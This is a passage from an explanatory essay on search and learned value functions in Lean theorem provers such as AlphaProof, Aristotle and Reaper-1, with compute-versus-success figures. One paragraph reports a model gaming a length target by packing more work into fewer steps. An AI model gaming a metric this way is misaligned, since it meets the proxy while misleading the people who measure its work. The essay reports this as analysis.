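In *REAP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) built an open prover on nearly the same rules, and with their settings this protection works slowly. Suppose six sampled tactics are equally likely and one is still untried. After 100 visits to the state, the untried tactic scores 0.05, while a tactic that should lead to a proof in ten steps scores 0.91. After 1,000 visits the untried tactic scores 1.4, so the search will have tried it by then. Progressive sampling is also slow. If the right tactic has a 5% probability, it has a 26% chance of being among the first six sampled. The search samples six more after about 150 visits, which raises the chance to 46%, and another six after about 470 visits, which raises it to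 60%.

AlphaProof also needs successes to learn from. Hubert and colleagues had a language model translate about one million problems into 80 million formal statements, many of them faulty. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each one. It concentrates on statements it solves only some of the time, and gives a statement a larger search budget after failures. But it lowers the priority of statements it never solves, so the hardest ones get fewer attempts.

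For a single very hard problem, AlphaProof generates hundreds of thousands of variants of it, such as special cases and possible lemmas, and trains on those it can solve. The table shows the percentage of problems solved from past IMOs and from the Putnam, a university competition. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

| Method and average compute per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
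| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Giving the search 360 times as much compute added about 11 points. Training on variants of the target problems solved many that the longer search had not. As with Polu and colleagues' inequalities, easier related problems supplied successes that the target problem did not. These results are for the whole system, so they don't separate the value function's contribution from the generator's.

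### Aristotle also learns from failures

The Harmonic team (2025), in *Aristotle*, handled failures differently. Their prover solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. They trained its value function on proved states and on nearby states that the prover had disproved or failed to prove "after significant effort", so the value function can learn to recognize dead ends. Some of the unproved states may still have proofs, but the effort requirement makes this less likely, much as more rollouts reduce false zeros.

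More unusually, Aristotle can also try to prove the negation of each goal, and if it succeeds, the goal is certainly hopeless. Failed rollouts can't prove that a prefix in ordinary language is hopeless, no matter how many there are. But attempts at disproof can also fail. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof had ten minutes to refute each wrong answer that a language model had proposed. It refuted 99% of them for the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the sixth.

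Aristotle's search uses an exploration bonus like AlphaProof's. It estimates a tactic's probability from how often the tactic appears among the samples, because using the probability of one exact wording would penalise tactics with several equivalent wordings. It also merges equivalent states, which avoids the double counting that affects flow when a solution has many wordings.

To succeed more often, Aristotle writes an informal proof, breaks it into lemmas, translates them into Lean and tries to prove each one. It keeps the lemmas it proves and revises the list if the theorem remains unproved. Between rounds, it can retrain on its own attempts.

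Lemmas help so much because Lean can check each one separately. Suppose a proof has four parts, and the generator gets each part right 5% of the time. It gets all four right in only one of every 160,000 attempts on average. With separate checks, it needs an average of 20 attempts per part, or 80 in total. This gain depends on dividing the proof into true, useful lemmas, which may be the hardest step.

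### How much the value matters in recent provers

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of a learned value. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model, Reaper-1, learned its value from successful proofs only, as AlphaProof did. They then replaced every predicted value with zero and repeated the search on miniF2F's 244 test problems. The prover solved 195 problems with the predicted values and 193 without them. On the 193 problems both versions solved, proofs averaged 16.5 tactics with the predicted values and 17.4 without.

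A difference of two problems could easily be chance, so the value mainly seems to have shortened proofs. But the test left little room for a larger effect. Each problem got 32 searches of up to 8,192 rounds, and 512 rounds per search were already enough for 188 problems. The generator had also trained on proofs found by a value-guided search, and switching off the value afterwards did not undo that training. PutnamBench, a set of 660 Putnam problems of which Reaper-1 solved 21, would have been a better test of whether the value helps when successes are rare.

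The length target counted steps, not the work inside them, so the model learned to pack more work into each step. Over training, proofs of the same 151 theorems shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2 on average, while median tactic length grew from 19 characters to 66. Lean guarantees that a proof is valid, but not that its step count reflects the work it involves.

A learned value may not be necessary. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, built a smaller prover whose learned value predicts the remaining depth of the proof. They call it an open question whether such a value beats plain best-first search. Their prover solved 50.8% of miniF2F, and they cite 72.95% for BFS-Prover, which has no learned value. The comparison isn't fair, however, because BFS-Prover starts from a large pretrained model.

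*Compile to Compress* (2026) keeps a learned value function but trains it on pairwise comparisons, the kind of objective that Hong and colleagues criticise. Its search uses Lean's error messages to repair failed proofs. It picks the next proof to repair at random, with higher-valued proofs more likely to be chosen. After each round, it adds the new attempts to the training data, so the value function can learn from repairs that random search would seldom reach. By contrast, a ranking verifier trained once on a fixed generator's samples can learn only from the pairs in those samples.

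Many of the strongest provers of 2026 are language-model agents that plan, call Lean and revise their work. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that newer provers sometimes replace explicit search with the model's own reasoning. By August 2026, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* had solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, using about 18 lemmas per proof. *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* (Liu, 2026) reports solving that year's whole competition with general-purpose models, so its agent had no value function trained for proof search.

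Agents have also gone beyond competition problems. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an agent system that proved every target theorem from two research papers. Aristotle left gaps in both, after more than 40 hours on one and more than 24 hours on the other. An earlier version of LeanMarathon stalled on one of the papers with 26 gaps, so how a system divides and tracks the work probably matters a great deal.

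### Where there is no exact checker

AlphaProof and Aristotle are good evidence that systems using discriminative scores can find very rare proofs, but weaker evidence that the scores are responsible. In both systems, the search could return to low-scoring states, and the generator kept learning from new successes, which came from easier variants or lemmas. A frozen generator with a single round of beam search has none of these advantages.

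Some of the methods would also fail without Lean. Researchers could train a value function on successful written solutions alone, since training problems come with known answers. But in use, wrong solutions also reach an ending, and a value function trained only on successes would not have learned to score them low. The system would still need a second verifier to choose among the finished solutions.

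Dividing a problem into lemmas becomes risky too. Suppose a verifier that accepts 80% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones replaces Lean in the earlier four-part proof. If 5% of the generator's attempts at each part are correct, only 30% of the accepted attempts are correct. A system that kept the first accepted attempt at each part would get all four right less than 1% of the time, and more search would not improve that figure.

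Translating ordinary problems into Lean only partly solves this, because the kernel checks the proof of the formal statement, not whether that statement matches the original question. AlphaProof's translation system produced a correct statement on its first try for 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems. The figure was 33.3% for combinatorics, the field of the seating puzzle. At the IMO, people wrote the formal statements for both AlphaProof and Aristotle.
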